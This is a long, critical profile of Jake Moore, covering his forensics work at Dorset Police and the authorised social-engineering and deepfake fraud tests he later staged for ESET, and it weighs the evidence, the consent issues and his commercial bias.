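# Jake Moore: from Dorset Police digital forensics to ESET cybersecurity adviser

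## Fourteen years at Dorset Police

Jake Moore is the global cybersecurity adviser at ESET, a security software company with its UK office in Bournemouth, on the south coast of England. Before joining in 2018, he spent 14 years with Dorset Police, the local force, mostly recovering evidence from computers and phones. Journalists ask him about AI fraud partly because he stages it, with permission, to test companies. Leading Authorities' *Jake Moore* (2025), a speaker agency's profile, lists him as the resident cybersecurity expert on ITV's Good Morning Britain and a commentator for the BBC, Sky News and CNN. National Cyber Security Show's *Jake Moore* lists talks on hacking facial recognition in 2025 and on "The Deepfake Interview" in 2026. The subject is in demand, and *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reported research by the analyst firm Gartner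 in which 41% of chief information security officers had faced an AI deepfake attack in the past year.

Digital forensics is the recovery and interpretation of data from computers, phones and other devices for use as evidence in court. CyBOK's *Forensics* (2021), part of an academic reference work on cybersecurity, emphasises the use of scientific tools to identify, collect and analyse digital traces. Social engineering means getting access, information or money by deceiving people instead of breaking technology, for example by talking a helpdesk into resetting another person's password. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that AI has made or altered so that it appears to show a real person or event. A voice clone is an AI imitation of a particular person's voice, built from recordings, that can be made to say anything. Moore began publishing on deepfakes only after he had left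 the police. WeLiveSecurity's *Jake Moore*, his profile on ESET's news site, lists an article of his on the subject dated October 2019.

### From the filing room to the forensics unit

Most of the published detail about Moore's early career comes from Moore himself. The fullest version is his interview with the journalist Eleanor Dallaway for Infosecurity Magazine, about four years after he joined ESET. He grew up in Dorset, a "middle-of-the-road C student" by his own description, and took a degree in mathematics and statistics at Kingston University, in south-west London. The ESET profile gives the same degree but names no university. Moore told Dallaway that he came home every weekend because he missed the beach, which makes sense only if he studied somewhere else, so Kingston is much better supported than a university in Bournemouth.

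He did not enjoy the mathematics. Six months before the end of the course, his mother told him to find something he loved. He joked that he loved bank robberies, and she suggested that he join the police and learn how to stop them. He applied for nine jobs at Dorset Police and got no interviews. Then the head of human resources rang to offer him work as a filing assistant at £10,000 a year if he stopped sending in his CV. He started four days later.

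In the police canteen, Moore sat at different tables and asked people what they did. One of them was the chief of police, who called him in later that day and offered him crime data to analyse for patterns and trends in maps and graphs. His first report was well received, and he became a crime analyst in the intelligence department, where he worked with the robbery and burglary squads. Moore is the only source for these anecdotes.

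Two or three years after Moore joined, the force set up a high-tech crime unit, which later became the Digital Forensics Unit. He had taken only one computing module in his degree, but the force gave him an analyst's job in the unit and sent him on courses in digital forensics and ethical hacking, which is breaking into systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses. Small units like this were normal. According to *An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital* (2022), a national review by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, traditionally only specialist teams did computer examinations, and these teams grew with little planning as demand rose.

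Moore told Dallaway that he spent nine years in the unit, the last two as its head. Other sources give slightly different dates. The best is a Dorset Police announcement from August 2016, which the local news site Dorset View published. The force said that Moore had worked there for 12 years, had been a digital forensics examiner for six years before becoming head of digital forensics, and had started a new job on 1 August. Professional Security, a trade magazine, printed the same details in the same words, so it isn't independent support. These figures mean he joined the force in about 2004. Six years as an examiner and two as head would put the start of his forensic work in about 2008. The nine years he gave Dallaway would make it 2007, while a 2020 speaker profile, ITPro's *Jake Moore, Eset*, dates his crime investigations from 2009 to 2016. Training may explain the gap, if he spent a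 year or more on courses before taking his own cases. The end date is much more certain than the start because Dorset Police published it at the time.

### From seized device to Crown Court

Moore described the examiner's job in ESET's *How to catch a cybercriminal?* (2020), an article he wrote about a year and a half after leaving the force. The cases included murder, child abuse and fraud. Detectives seized the devices, and the suspect was in custody or out on bail while the examiner worked. An analysis could take a day or a few months, depending on the size of the case and the condition and security of the device.

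The examiner first makes an image of the drive, a complete digital copy, and works from that so that the original stays unchanged. If the owner has used full-disk encryption, which scrambles everything on the drive, the copy is unreadable without the passcode. Dorset Police could then send the drive to the National Technical Assistance Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, whose computers tried one passcode after another until one worked, which could take any length of time. Phones were easier to unlock, and the unit could usually do it in-house, especially if the owner had not yet installed the latest operating system.

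Once inside, the examiner reads search histories, photographs, chats and log files, including material the owner believed was gone. Moore compares deleting a file to ripping the contents page out of a book, because the text is still there but nothing shows which page it is on. The examiner can recover the file as long as the device has not written new data over it. In child abuse cases, Moore located the images and the separate Paedophile Online Investigation Team graded them by seriousness. The force gave everyone who did this work counselling every six months.

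A forensic examiner has to connect the data on a device with a person. In one murder inquiry Moore received a blood-stained laptop, copied the drive and checked the logs from around the time of the killing. Just after the killing, someone had searched Google for how to get rid of a dead body. Moore remarks that anyone could have typed this. Suspects also used what examiners call the "Trojan defence", the claim that malware had put the material on the machine without the owner's knowledge. Moore then had to go back to his copy of the drive and disprove the claim, and sometimes the court case stopped until he had.

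Defence lawyers would typically wait to see the prosecution's evidence and then attack it, sometimes with an independent examiner of their own. Moore prepared by training with a lawyer who worked for both sides and taught him the tactics he would meet. The arithmetic of an English jury helps the defence: a conviction needs at least ten of the twelve jurors, so three doubters are enough to prevent one. Where the forensic evidence was solid, though, defendants often gave in. In a 2014 case of possessing indecent images, the defendant had refused to answer questions and pleaded not guilty, then changed the plea when Moore appeared with years of Google searches and the contents of an encrypted folder. (Moore is a less reliable guide to what follows a verdict. The article has the Crown Prosecution Service deliver the sentence, which is the judge's job.)

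### Advising people before the crime

On 1 August 2016 Moore became Dorset Police's cyber-crime prevention officer, a newly created role. The force said he would give talks and advice in businesses, schools and other places across the county. In the announcement, Moore said he had often felt "exasperation" at how many of the crimes he had come across could have been prevented with a few simple steps.

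Dallaway writes that the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, backed and funded the post. The 2016 announcement does not mention this, but quotes the county's elected police and crime commissioner, Martyn Underhill, who linked the role to his pledge on online safety. The two accounts are compatible, since Dorset Police describes its Cyber Crime Unit as part of a national network called Cyber Protect, and central funding for a local post in such a network would be unremarkable. Eventful Lives' podcast *Cyber Security Expert Hacks My Phone* describes Moore as having been asked to "head up a Home Office scheme" that advised Vodafone, the Bank of England and Facebook. The announcement supports a much smaller role, that of one officer working in one county.

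For Safer Internet Day in February 2017, Moore's unit set young people a crossword and a decoding exercise. Dorset View's *Dorset Police cyber challenge hacked by youngsters interested in online security* records 41 correct answers to the first part and 39 people who finished both. The winner, a 17-year-old from Dorchester, got a day in the Cyber Crime Unit. Moore told Dallaway that he went to every corner of Dorset twice, speaking to small businesses, large companies, law firms and the Women's Institute. He had a rough start, when ITV came to interview him on his first day and he overheard the journalist wondering how to trust someone who needed to be asked the same question three times.

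By the following summer he was warning about social engineering. In Heart's local radio item *Dorset Police Cyber Officer Warns Of Rise In 'Social Engineering'* (2017), he told listeners that offenders were searching Facebook, Instagram and Twitter for clues. In October 2017, in SALT.agency's *Cyber Security interview with Dorset Police Cyber Crime Unit*, he described social engineering as people trying to get past a building's security, or finding out the name of someone's first school to answer a security question and reset a password. (He later talked his way into a police station, with permission.) He advised using a password manager and switching on two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password, for every account.

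In that interview, Moore said the businesses he met each week regularly told him about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay. He said they tended not to report it because they feared the publicity. The National Cyber Security Centre had counted just over 1,000 incidents in its first year, while Moore had expected a hundred times as many.

### Encryption, Tor and the missing summonses

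Explaining why he left the police, Moore said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Q&A* that encryption and "dark web browsers" such as Tor had done immense damage to the detection of cybercrime. Tor hides a user's location by passing traffic through a chain of other computers. He said the detection rate fell dramatically between 2012 and 2018. In his first years in forensics, the Crown Court called him as an expert witness several times a month, but at the end of 2017 he realised that it had not summoned him all year.

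Moore gives no figures for the detection rate. His only numbers are for court summonses, and they are weak evidence for his claim because his change of job explains most of the drop to zero in 2017. He had stopped working as a forensic examiner in the summer of 2016, and courts want to hear from the person who examined the device. A completely empty year is still a little surprising, since he describes devices waiting well over 12 months for examination, and some older cases might have called him back. But he also says defendants pleaded guilty once they saw the evidence, and two years as head of the unit had probably left him with fewer cases of his own.

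It does not explain a decline that began in 2012, when he was still in the laboratory, and here a Dorset case gives him some support. Dorset View's *Man jailed for downloading thousands of indecent images of children* describes a search in April 2016. Officers woke a man and told him not to touch his laptop. He lunged to switch it off, but one of them stopped him. He later admitted that the police would never have got into it if he had succeeded, so encryption could decide a case within seconds. His encrypted devices held 5,500 gigabytes of data, with more than 70,000 indecent images and videos of children. The case also shows that forensic evidence still reached the Crown Court in the year without summonses. The man had pleaded guilty in November 2016 but disputed the facts, and at a hearing in Bournemouth in August 2017 he had no answer to the examiners' finding that he had been viewing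 abuse images days before his arrest.

Moore's 2020 article is more mixed than his claim. In it, he calls full-disk encryption the biggest hurdle for examiners, but he also credits GCHQ's centre with "an incredible success rate" against encrypted drives and says that locked phones were usually no problem.

Official inspections from those years suggest other causes as well. HMIC's *PEEL* (2016), a report on Dorset Police by the same inspectorate under its earlier name, draws on visits in autumn 2015, when Moore was running digital forensics. The inspectors rated the force good at investigating crime but said it needed better arrangements for retrieving evidence from smartphones, tablets and other devices. They said this weakness was delaying some investigations. If Moore is right that his unit could open most phones, the delays probably came more from a backlog of devices waiting to be examined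 than from phones the unit couldn't unlock.

Nationally, part of the problem lay with officers outside the laboratories. Inspectors for HMICFRS's *Real lives, real crimes*, a 2015 study of digital crime, spoke to many who did not know how to obtain evidence from digital media. One, aged 46, told them, "I do not have a computer; what do I know about Facebook?" In one force, the newest recruit did the online training for the whole shift. By the time of the inspectorate's 2022 review, after Moore had left, more than 25,000 devices were awaiting examination, some forces were taking 18 months to start on one, and a typical smartphone held 128 gigabytes, compared with an average of 16 in 2013.

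An ITPro podcast featuring Moore attributes the shortage of cybercrime convictions to anonymity tools, thin police resources and offenders in other jurisdictions. That explanation fits the evidence better than encryption and Tor alone. Unreported crime is another cause, since the police cannot investigate a ransomware attack that a company hides. Encryption and Tor did make some cases impossible, and Moore was well placed to see it, but the available evidence does not show how much of the decline they caused or how large the decline in Dorset was.

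Moore also had other reasons for leaving. He told Dallaway he knew he would not stay in the police much longer because he was "needing more money", though he found it hard to leave a workplace he compares to a family. In the 2020 article he wrote that he did not miss the "not guilty" verdicts in cases where he was sure the defendant was guilty. His only recorded complaint from before he left, in August 2016, was about preventable crime and did not mention encryption. He came across ESET while looking for Dorset businesses he had not yet visited, and joined it in 2018.

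## The move to ESET and the work of a public adviser

ESET has developed security software for more than 30 years and sells it to businesses and households. Its head office is in Bratislava, Slovakia (Jánošík, Kubovič and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence at ESET*).

Moore wanted to work at ESET as soon as he found it, but he did not rely on a CV. He and the council started the Dorset Cyber Alliance for local organisations, including the council itself, the police and ESET. He told Dallaway that he pitched the alliance to Malcolm Tuck, ESET's UK managing director, and invited him to the launch because "I needed him to know who I was". He spent a year liking Tuck's posts online. In February 2018 he asked Tuck out for coffee and offered to build ESET's brand and people's trust in it.

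Tuck gave Moore three weeks to prepare a presentation for the global chief sales officer and warned him that he would not make the man laugh, but Moore says he did. When the sales chief invited questions, Moore asked where he could hang up his cycling clothes. He got the job and wrote his own job specification. Between the two jobs he took six weeks off during a heatwave, which suggests he started in the summer of 2018.

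As with the canteen stories, Moore is the only source for this one. His approach to Tuck had a lot in common with social engineering, since he picked a target, studied him and arranged a good reason to meet, although he used his real name and the alliance was real. The story also means that he was hoping to join ESET for about a year while the police paid him to advise Dorset businesses. That was a slightly awkward position for a police adviser, although Moore told Dallaway that he sold nothing in that job, and nothing in her account suggests that he steered anyone towards ESET's products.

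According to *Lessons from Jake Moore, the WHO behind ESET’s awesome content*, an undated profile by a content marketer, ESET hired Moore to be its public face in the UK because the company was loved by IT professionals and well known in Europe, but not well known to the wider British public.

### From UK spokesperson to global adviser

ESET's profile of Moore lists his first position as Security Specialist and spokesperson for ESET UK. He was still a Cyber Security Specialist in September 2020, when the trade news site Security MEA published an opinion piece by him. He has the same title in the author's note, dated 9 March 2022, beside *Malware* (Moore, 2022), a page of tips on ESET's website for parents. Security MEA called him Global Security Advisor on 12 September 2022, and a month later Infosecurity Magazine called him global cybersecurity advisor in a report on one of his talks.

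The change therefore probably came between March and September 2022. The September date is firmer, because author's notes and speaker pages go out of date. In March 2026, Moore's Tech Show London page still had "Cyber Security Specialist" at the top and the newer title in the text below. His contributor page at Infosecurity Magazine has the newer title at the top and the older one in the text. So Moore may already have had the new title in March 2022, and ESET may not have updated the parents' site. "Global Security Advisor" and "Global Cybersecurity Advisor" seem to be the same job, since ESET's profile uses the first and conference organisers mostly use the second.

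Moore's work seems much the same under the new title, though the title sounds like a promotion from a British role to an international one. He described the work to Dallaway as building trust and figuring out how to make people understand cybersecurity and care about it, which is close to what he had offered Tuck in 2018.

### Comment, stories and talks

Part of Moore's job is commenting on cybersecurity news. *Lessons from Jake Moore* calls him the "go to expert" for television and radio when a story breaks, and by 2020 ITPro was listing the Guardian, the Independent and Forbes among the publications he commented in.

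His own articles usually start with something that happened to him or to someone he knows. When a hacker took over the Instagram account of a friend's wife, she asked Moore how to get it back. He had never tried Instagram's recovery methods, so he tested them and wrote about it. When he is short of ideas, he goes through the ten apps he uses most and looks for a security angle. He told Dallaway that he spends months perfecting his blog posts, and that he judges a message by whether his wife would care about it, understand it and want to act on it. His 2020 article on police forensics takes the same approach. True stories are easy to remember, but each one shows only that an attack worked once, so readers need figures from elsewhere to know how common it is.

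The short videos began when a colleague in public relations suggested that Moore front ESET's first TikTok channel. ESET's usual customers were not on TikTok, but its future ones might be, and the company could reuse the videos on YouTube. One of them, a warning about scams on TikTok itself, had more than 1.1 million views by the time of the content marketer's profile. The profile ends by giving Moore and ESET an award, so its account is favourable to them. Moore also made a series called "Jake & Jack's Digital Hacks", and he calls all of this work training rather than content.

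Moore's subjects range well beyond AI. In *Global Cyberattacks*, a webinar for businesses, he warned companies against complacency, and in particular against believing that nobody would want to attack them. On 2 June 2026, at the Infosecurity Europe trade show, he spoke to the technology publisher EM360Tech about quantum computers, which could eventually break much of the encryption now in use. He said that people had always described quantum computing as ten years away, but that he now thought it was three to five. He also thought that top executives were dismissing the subject as hype because they did not understand it.

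Moore gave no reasons for the estimate in the published remarks, and quantum computing is a very different field from digital forensics. His other argument is stronger because it depends less on the date. Criminals can steal encrypted data now and keep it until a quantum computer can break the encryption. Moore called this a "time bomb" that would go off in the next five or ten years. If that is right, a company already has a problem if its records must stay secret for 15 years, though not if it is only protecting a password it will change next month. Moore had earlier blamed encryption for the fall in cybercrime detection, so his worry about losing it was a reversal.

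His comments on AI are mostly about deepfakes. In *Meta sees everything, Copy Fail, and a deepfake gets hired*, a 2026 episode of the Smashing Security podcast, Cluley asked him whether Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet were doing enough about them. Moore said it was better to verify who was on a call, for example through both people's phones, than to have software look for signs of a deepfake in the picture. A detector that works now might pass a newer fake as genuine a few months later. That would be worse than no detector, because the person on the call would have a reason to trust the fake. Moore was also wary of promoting any single check, since criminals would then focus on getting round it.

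He also gives many talks. An undated speaker biography on the webinar site BigMarker puts the number in the hundreds, with audiences including Vodafone, the Bank of England and Facebook. It mentions these talks separately from the Home Office scheme he piloted for his force in 2016, and the Eventful Lives podcast seems to have confused the two. Moore probably wrote the biography himself, because it switches between "he" and "my", as in "my police force". It is therefore weak evidence for the number of talks, though good evidence of how he describes his career.

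The dates of his main conference talks are better documented. Infosecurity Magazine reported on his 2022 talk at DTX Europe. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026* confirms that he spoke at RSAC, a large security conference in San Francisco, whose dates WeLiveSecurity had announced. The evidence for the other talks is advance publicity or the organisers' listings: International Security Expo's *The Rise of the Clones* (2024), TechBuzz Ireland for the Dublin conference IRISSCON, Tech Show London, and National Cyber Security Show.

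| Date | Event | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2022 | DTX Europe | – |
| 24 September 2024 | International Security & Resilience Conference | The Rise of the Clones |
| 6 November 2024 | IRISSCON, Dublin (keynote) | – |
| 8 April 2025 | National Cyber Security Show | Facing reality: Hacking facial recognition |
| 5 March 2026 | Cloud & Cyber Security Expo, Tech Show London (keynote) | The Deepfake Interview: Breaking In From the Inside |
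| 23–26 March 2026 | RSAC, San Francisco | Facing Reality: Hacking Facial Recognition |
| 28 April 2026 | National Cyber Security Show | The Deepfake Interview: Breaking In From the Inside |

it-sa 365, the website of the German security trade fair it-sa, also described one of his presentations in 2024, but its article gives no title and does not place the talk at the fair. Moore tends to use a talk more than once, and he gave the one on facial recognition in San Francisco almost a year after its listing in Britain.

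### "Unbiased" advice from a vendor

According to the biography on his Infosecurity Magazine page, Moore offers "unbiased cybersecurity support and advice" on behalf of ESET. He also used the word "unbiased" with Dallaway to describe his police work, when he promoted security but had no products to sell. The word suited that job better, because his salary now comes from a company that sells security products, and he got the job by pitching its head of sales an offer to build its brand.

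The Smashing Security episode shows how close Moore's advice can come to advertising. ESET was one of the episode's three sponsors. Cluley read an advertisement for the company partway through, interviewed Moore near the end, and then sent listeners to a web page about ESET's products. The other two sponsors got advertisements but no interview. When Cluley remarked that AI could help defenders too, Moore said ESET had used AI in its products for many years and would keep using it to stop attacks before they did harm. Cluley thanked ESET as a sponsor at the start, so listeners could allow for the connection, but he did not say whether the interview was part of the deal.

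Moore told Cluley how his first fake job interview had turned out but saved the ending of the second experiment for his conference talks, as most speakers would. The public therefore first heard that result in a stage performance, which makes it harder for anyone else to check.

ESET can benefit even when Moore does not mention a product. In December 2026 it added protection against AI-related threats to its software for households and small firms, including features called AI Conversation Security and AI Agent Security (Sugue, 2026, *ESET adds AI scam protection for consumers & small firms*). The more people worry about AI scams, the easier these features are to sell. Any bias is therefore more likely to show in which dangers Moore discusses and how alarming he makes them sound than in a recommendation to buy ESET's products.

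His practical advice is much less open to this criticism. When Cluley asked him what employers should do about fake applicants, Moore recommended phone calls, meeting people in person and, for applicants abroad, paying a third party there to meet them. None of this needs ESET's software. The identity checks he favoured for video calls came from other companies, and he advised against relying on deepfake detectors, which a security company might well want to sell.

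The best evidence in his favour is that his basic advice hardly changed when he moved to ESET. He recommended two-factor authentication as a police adviser in 2017, and his ESET profile still gives it as his golden rule, under the name multi-factor authentication. ESET sells multi-factor authentication, so the rule is not completely free of commercial interest. But he was giving this advice before he joined the company, and most large online services include the feature at no extra cost.

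It would still be wrong to call Moore "unbiased". He told the content marketer, apparently sincerely, that he had long been a fan of ESET and could not work for a company he did not believe in. It seems fair to follow his advice on protecting yourself without worrying much about who pays him, but to be more careful with his claims about how fast a threat is growing or how well ESET's products deal with it.

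Moore told Dallaway that he stayed at ESET partly because his police job was "only one job away", which allowed him to earn people's trust, and that two jobs away would not have the same effect. He is probably right about audiences, and organisers' biographies still mentioned his 14 years in the police in 2026. But by then he had been out of the police for about eight years and out of the forensics laboratory for ten, which counting jobs does not show. His police career is good evidence that he understands how investigations work, but it does not make him independent of ESET, and the trust that audiences give a former police employee is part of what the company pays for.

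## Deceiving companies with permission, and the turn to AI

Most of the attacks Moore describes in his talks are tests approved in advance by someone in authority at the target, such as a chief executive, a head of security or the owner of a small firm. The people he deceives do not know about the test and usually work for whoever approved it.

Like the true stories in his articles, a successful test shows only that an attack worked once. Moore also picks his targets, often from people he knows, and can test only those who agree, so his results leave out organisations careful enough to refuse. When an interviewer in ESET's *None Of Us Think We'll Ever Get Hacked* asked whether any business had been immune, he said no, and that he had got exactly what he wanted "every single time". He also said that the Bank of England had refused when he asked to try something on its network.

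In *Your voice is my password* (ESET Ireland, 2023), his account of a test with a cloned voice, Moore explains why he uses this method. He writes that the police taught him to think like a criminal, and that the more a person thinks and even acts like one, without becoming one, the better protected that person can be. This makes good sense for whoever plans the attack, who has to look for the same weak points as a thief, but less for the staff being deceived, who do none of that thinking and only find out afterwards that they made a mistake.

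### A police station, a television researcher and "Jessica"

Moore began giving hacking demonstrations while he was still with the police. The organisers of a digital innovation event wanted something livelier than advice, so he hacked into an email account on stage in front of 500 people. He told Intelligent CISO, a trade magazine, that the account's owner had agreed and that he read none of the emails.

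Moore got into the police station shortly after he joined ESET, and WeLiveSecurity lists this as the highlight of his career. He told Dallaway that he prepared for three weeks, then dressed like a detective and carried a big box to hide that his lanyard had no badge. A man leaving the lift used his key to send Moore up to the third floor. There, someone who used to know him said he could not be in the building unaccompanied and took him back to the foyer. That was the right response, but nobody made sure he left. Moore went up the stairs, pretending to be on the phone, and people held the doors open for him.

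Moore took a laptop and found its encryption key on a sticker underneath. The key got him past full-disk encryption, which had been the biggest hurdle in his forensic work. He then convinced the IT helpdesk that he was the head of professional standards, the department that deals with complaints against officers, and got into that officer's account. The account gave him access to the personal data of suspects, victims and police officers.

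Moore posed as "Jack", an assistant television producer, at a luxury golf club. He first visited to introduce himself and praise the course. When he returned a week later, the staff left him alone with the club's computers.

Moore also used television as cover in his best-known early test. The chief executive of a Dorset company, who was due to debate internet security with Moore, bet that Moore could not hack him. According to ITPro's *What are you giving away on social media?*, Moore had three weeks and boasted that he would even get the man's shoe size. He made a LinkedIn profile for a woman who supposedly worked at ITV. The chief executive was expecting an attack, so Moore approached his personal assistant and offered the company a place in a programme about digital marketing. She accepted at once. Moore sent her an application form for her boss, which asked for his shoe size and for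 a password to set up an ITV account. Her boss completed it about 15 minutes later. His password combined his football club with his year of birth, and Moore found both on the man's public Facebook page.

Moore called the woman "Jessica" in his DTX Europe talk. After hearing about the first test, the chief information security officer of a large law firm in Bournemouth asked him to try the same persona on her colleagues and gave him a list of names. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 65% of them accepted Jessica's request on LinkedIn and 80% on Instagram. Moore changed Jessica's background from television to law and had her ask what it was like to work at the firm. Three men replied quickly and flirtatiously, and all opened the files she sent.

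Accepting a stranger's request is ordinary behaviour on a networking site and gives away little by itself, so the acceptance rates are less alarming than they sound. The three men who opened files are the more serious result, though the report does not say how long the list they came from was. The men sat in a row and had been talking about the woman they were all chatting to. They then reported themselves to the security officer, and Moore praised them for it. Fake profiles are a recognised problem outside his tests too. The University of Portsmouth's *fake social media accounts could be the cause of serious security breaches* reports that more than half of the professionals surveyed did not feel confident about spotting one.

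The dates conflict. Infosecurity Magazine dates the start of the LinkedIn work to February 2022 and says Moore had the profile for a few months before he used it on the chief executive. ITPro covered that test in a June issue, gave Moore his older job title, and quoted a message about how companies were coping "in the wake of GDPR", the European data protection law that took effect in May 2018. A profile begun in February 2022 would hardly have left time for the attack, the debate and a magazine article by that June. The February date refers to an attempt on several employees of one company, which fits the law firm test rather than the one on the chief executive. The television test most likely took place in 2021 or earlier, and the law firm test in 2022.

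Moore took Jessica's photograph from a website that uses AI to generate faces of people who do not exist. No other part of the deception needed AI. He built up her history, connections and messages by hand, and these were mostly what persuaded people.

### From a generated photograph to a cloned voice

Moore warned about AI fraud well before he used AI much himself. In 2019, news came out that criminals had imitated the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded the head of a British subsidiary to send €220,000 to a supposed Hungarian supplier. Moore told Verdict, a business technology site, that he expected "a huge rise" in such crimes. He said a convincing video fake took about 17 hours of footage, but a voice needed much less. He advised anyone who received a call about a large transfer to ring back on a number from their own address book.

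His article "Deepfakes: When seeing isn't believing" followed on 31 October 2019, according to WeLiveSecurity, and ESET Ireland reposted it the next day. IT-Online, a South African news site, published a text with nearly the same opening under the name of Carey van Vlaanderen, ESET South Africa's chief executive. It is probably the same article reissued. The IT-Online text predicts that a few short Instagram clips will one day be enough to make a believable fake, and that the victims will then include "the boss, our colleagues, our peers, our family". It also calls for better technology to detect deepfakes. If Moore wrote that part, he later changed his mind, and by 2026 was advising companies not to rely on detectors.

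Moore tried the boss scenario in 2023. A colleague had cloned his voice as a joke, and the quality surprised Moore so much that he decided to use the same software to steal from a small business. He asked the owner, whom he calls Harry, for permission. Harry often posted short promotional videos on YouTube. Moore joined several of them into a sample and within minutes had a clone that could read out anything he typed.

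He then took over Harry's WhatsApp account through a SIM swap, which moves a victim's phone number to a SIM card the attacker controls. Harry had agreed to this too. Moore waited until Harry was at a business lunch on a nearby island, then used the account to send the company's financial director, "Sally", a voice message in Harry's voice. It mentioned where Harry was, asked her to pay £250 to the "floor plan guy", a new contractor, and said the bank details would follow. The money was in Moore's personal account within 16 minutes of the first message. He later refunded it.

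Moore says it worked because the message came from the chief executive's number, the story matched what Harry was doing that day, and the voice sounded like him. Sally said in the debrief that this was "more than enough" verification.

The hijacked account probably did the most to make the deception work. It put the request into an existing conversation, under a name Sally had no reason to question, and any reply would have gone to Moore. It also weakened the advice he had given in 2019, because a call to Harry's usual mobile number would have reached the SIM card in Moore's possession. He would then have had to hold a live conversation as Harry, which is harder than typing a message for a clone to read. The story gave Sally a reason for the payment and for Harry's absence from the office. The small sum must have helped too, though Moore does not list it, because few financial directors would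 treat a £250 payment with as much caution as one for £250,000.

It is harder to judge how much the voice contributed, because Moore did not send the same request as plain text to a comparable company. Sally might have paid anyway, and "more than enough" suggests that less would have convinced her. Kemp, Kalutarage and Al-Kadri (2025), in *AI-Powered Spearphishing Cyber Attacks*, found that 66% of participants failed to identify AI-generated audio as fake, compared with 43% for video, so it is unsurprising that the clone fooled Sally, who was not looking for a fake. But even a convincing voice may not be the reason someone pays, and Moore's article shows that criminals often do without one. He describes a scammer who impersonated a friend of his, an executive at an IT company, in an ordinary WhatsApp message. The scammer used a business account, which displayed the friend's name instead of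 an unknown number. Moore saw through it, but he thought many people would not.

The test shows that voice cloning had become cheap and quick enough for a criminal to add it to a fraud that might have worked anyway, without needing to know which part convinced the victim.

### A ride to Australia and a real theft

For his next experiment, Moore wanted to test the limits of a deepfake video. According to *Real or fraud* (Sievers, 2024), he asked his acquaintances but found nobody willing until he persuaded Jason Gault, who runs a British recruitment agency with about 40 employees.

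It started with a bet that Moore could get into Gault's office. He copied Gault's access card, walked in and posed for the security cameras. He asked an employee to photograph him with his feet on the boardroom table, and sent Gault the picture. Then, with Gault's agreement, Moore broke into Gault's LinkedIn account and asked to keep it for 48 hours, while Gault was on holiday in Tenerife.

Gault is a keen racing cyclist. Moore made a video that appeared to show Gault sitting outside a Spanish restaurant with other riders and announcing that he was going to cycle to Australia. More than 4,000 people saw it within hours. Many called the plan absurd, but others offered money, equipment and a well-paid sponsorship deal. Gault's wife was annoyed that he had not told her about the trip. His 14-year-old daughter saw through the video immediately and told him, "Dad, it's not you". The offers kept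 coming, and Gault rang Moore to end the experiment early.

Sievers writes that nobody questioned the video, which cannot be quite right if Gault's daughter did. The view count does not show how many people believed it. The sponsorship offers are better evidence, since people do not usually offer to sponsor something they think is a joke. But the fake was again posted on a real account. Gault's contacts saw it on his own page, it was about a sport he was known for, and most of them had less reason than his daughter to study his face.

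Criminals had already used the technique on a much larger scale. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video conference in which everyone else was a deepfake made to look like a company manager. The employee sent the criminals about $25 million, which they did not return. *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams* (2025), published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, puts the loss at £20 million.

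The Arup case is better evidence than either of Moore's tests that the fake itself can matter, because a whole meeting of fake colleagues had to convince the victim. But criminals rarely rely on a fake alone. ICAEW describes a case from early 2020 in which a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates transferred $35 million after a call in his director's cloned voice. The callers had supported the story with emails naming a lawyer supposedly handling the deal.

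Real cases are hard to study in detail. The German voice fraud became public only because the parent company's insurer discussed it, without naming the companies. Because Moore stages his attacks, he can say exactly what he sent, to whom and how long the victim took to pay, which is a good argument for staging attacks as well as studying real ones.

### What the boss cannot consent to

Moore seeks permission because, without it, a test could be a crime. He has not always described getting it the same way. Sievers (2026), in *Beating 261 competitors*, writes that Moore applied for a job under a false identity, secured an interview, and only then worried that this might be a criminal offence and told the managing director. Moore told Cluley that he had looked for a company that would allow the experiment and got permission from a chief executive he knew. In Sievers's version, the company was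 already dealing with a false application before anyone there had agreed to the test.

He later repeated the experiment at another company with a female persona. Sievers and HRD's *She beat 261 applicants for the job. She wasn't real* both mention permission only for the first application, so it is unclear from these accounts whether anyone in charge at the second company agreed to the test.

Even clear permission covers only part of what these tests do. A chief executive can accept a risk to the company's money and computers. It is much harder to see how he can consent on his assistant's behalf to her being fooled and then told about it in front of her colleagues. At the end of the television test, Moore explained the trick on stage and the staff laughed. The assistant then spoke up from the back of the room to say she had told her mother she was going to be on TV. Moore told ITPro that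 he still feels "slightly bad" about it.

Other tests affected people who had no connection with the person giving permission. The victims and suspects whose records Moore could open from the police account had not consented, and neither had the people who offered to sponsor Gault. Those would-be sponsors were outside Gault's company, so nobody in it could consent for them, and some may have felt foolish when they learned the truth.

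By the time of the job interviews, Moore had become more careful about embarrassing people. He told Cluley that the chief executive wanted to bring him in and tell everyone what had happened, but that he argued against it. He said anyone could have fallen for it and he did not want the interviewers to feel silly, as some people do after clicking a link in a phishing exercise. He turned the job down with an excuse. He now shows the interviews in his talks with the faces blurred and the voices changed. HRD says that neither firm learned it had been duped, because Moore felt too guilty to tell them. This conflicts with the podcast, in which the first chief executive knew everything, but in both accounts the interviewers were not told.

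This was kinder than exposing them on stage, but the interviewers cannot object to their part in a conference talk if they do not know about it, and they will be no better prepared for the next fake applicant. Telling them privately would have dealt with both problems. In ICAEW's article, Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor at Loughborough University, recommends that companies arrange aftercare for duped staff, who may feel stigmatised and embarrassed. The voice-clone test came closest to this, since Moore held a debrief with the company and heard Sally's side.

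### Whether a staged attack teaches anything

Moore defends his method mostly as a way to teach the people who hear the story later. He told ESET's interviewer that when he started teaching security, people were bored of hearing the same instructions but had probably not read a catchy story about something that really happened. He tries to be funny and brief, and says six-hour training videos do not work. He also told Intelligent CISO that awareness should never come across as scaremongering.

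Researchers have measured something similar in simulated phishing, in which an employer sends its staff fake scam emails and shows a training page to anyone who clicks. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three such emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of one company and interviewed 25 of them. Training made people less likely to fall for the next email, but few read the material, and a simple warning about consequences worked as well. Making the most susceptible employees complete the training brought no significant improvement. The researchers concluded that the exercise helps by reminding people of the threat, and that the problem is attention more than knowledge.

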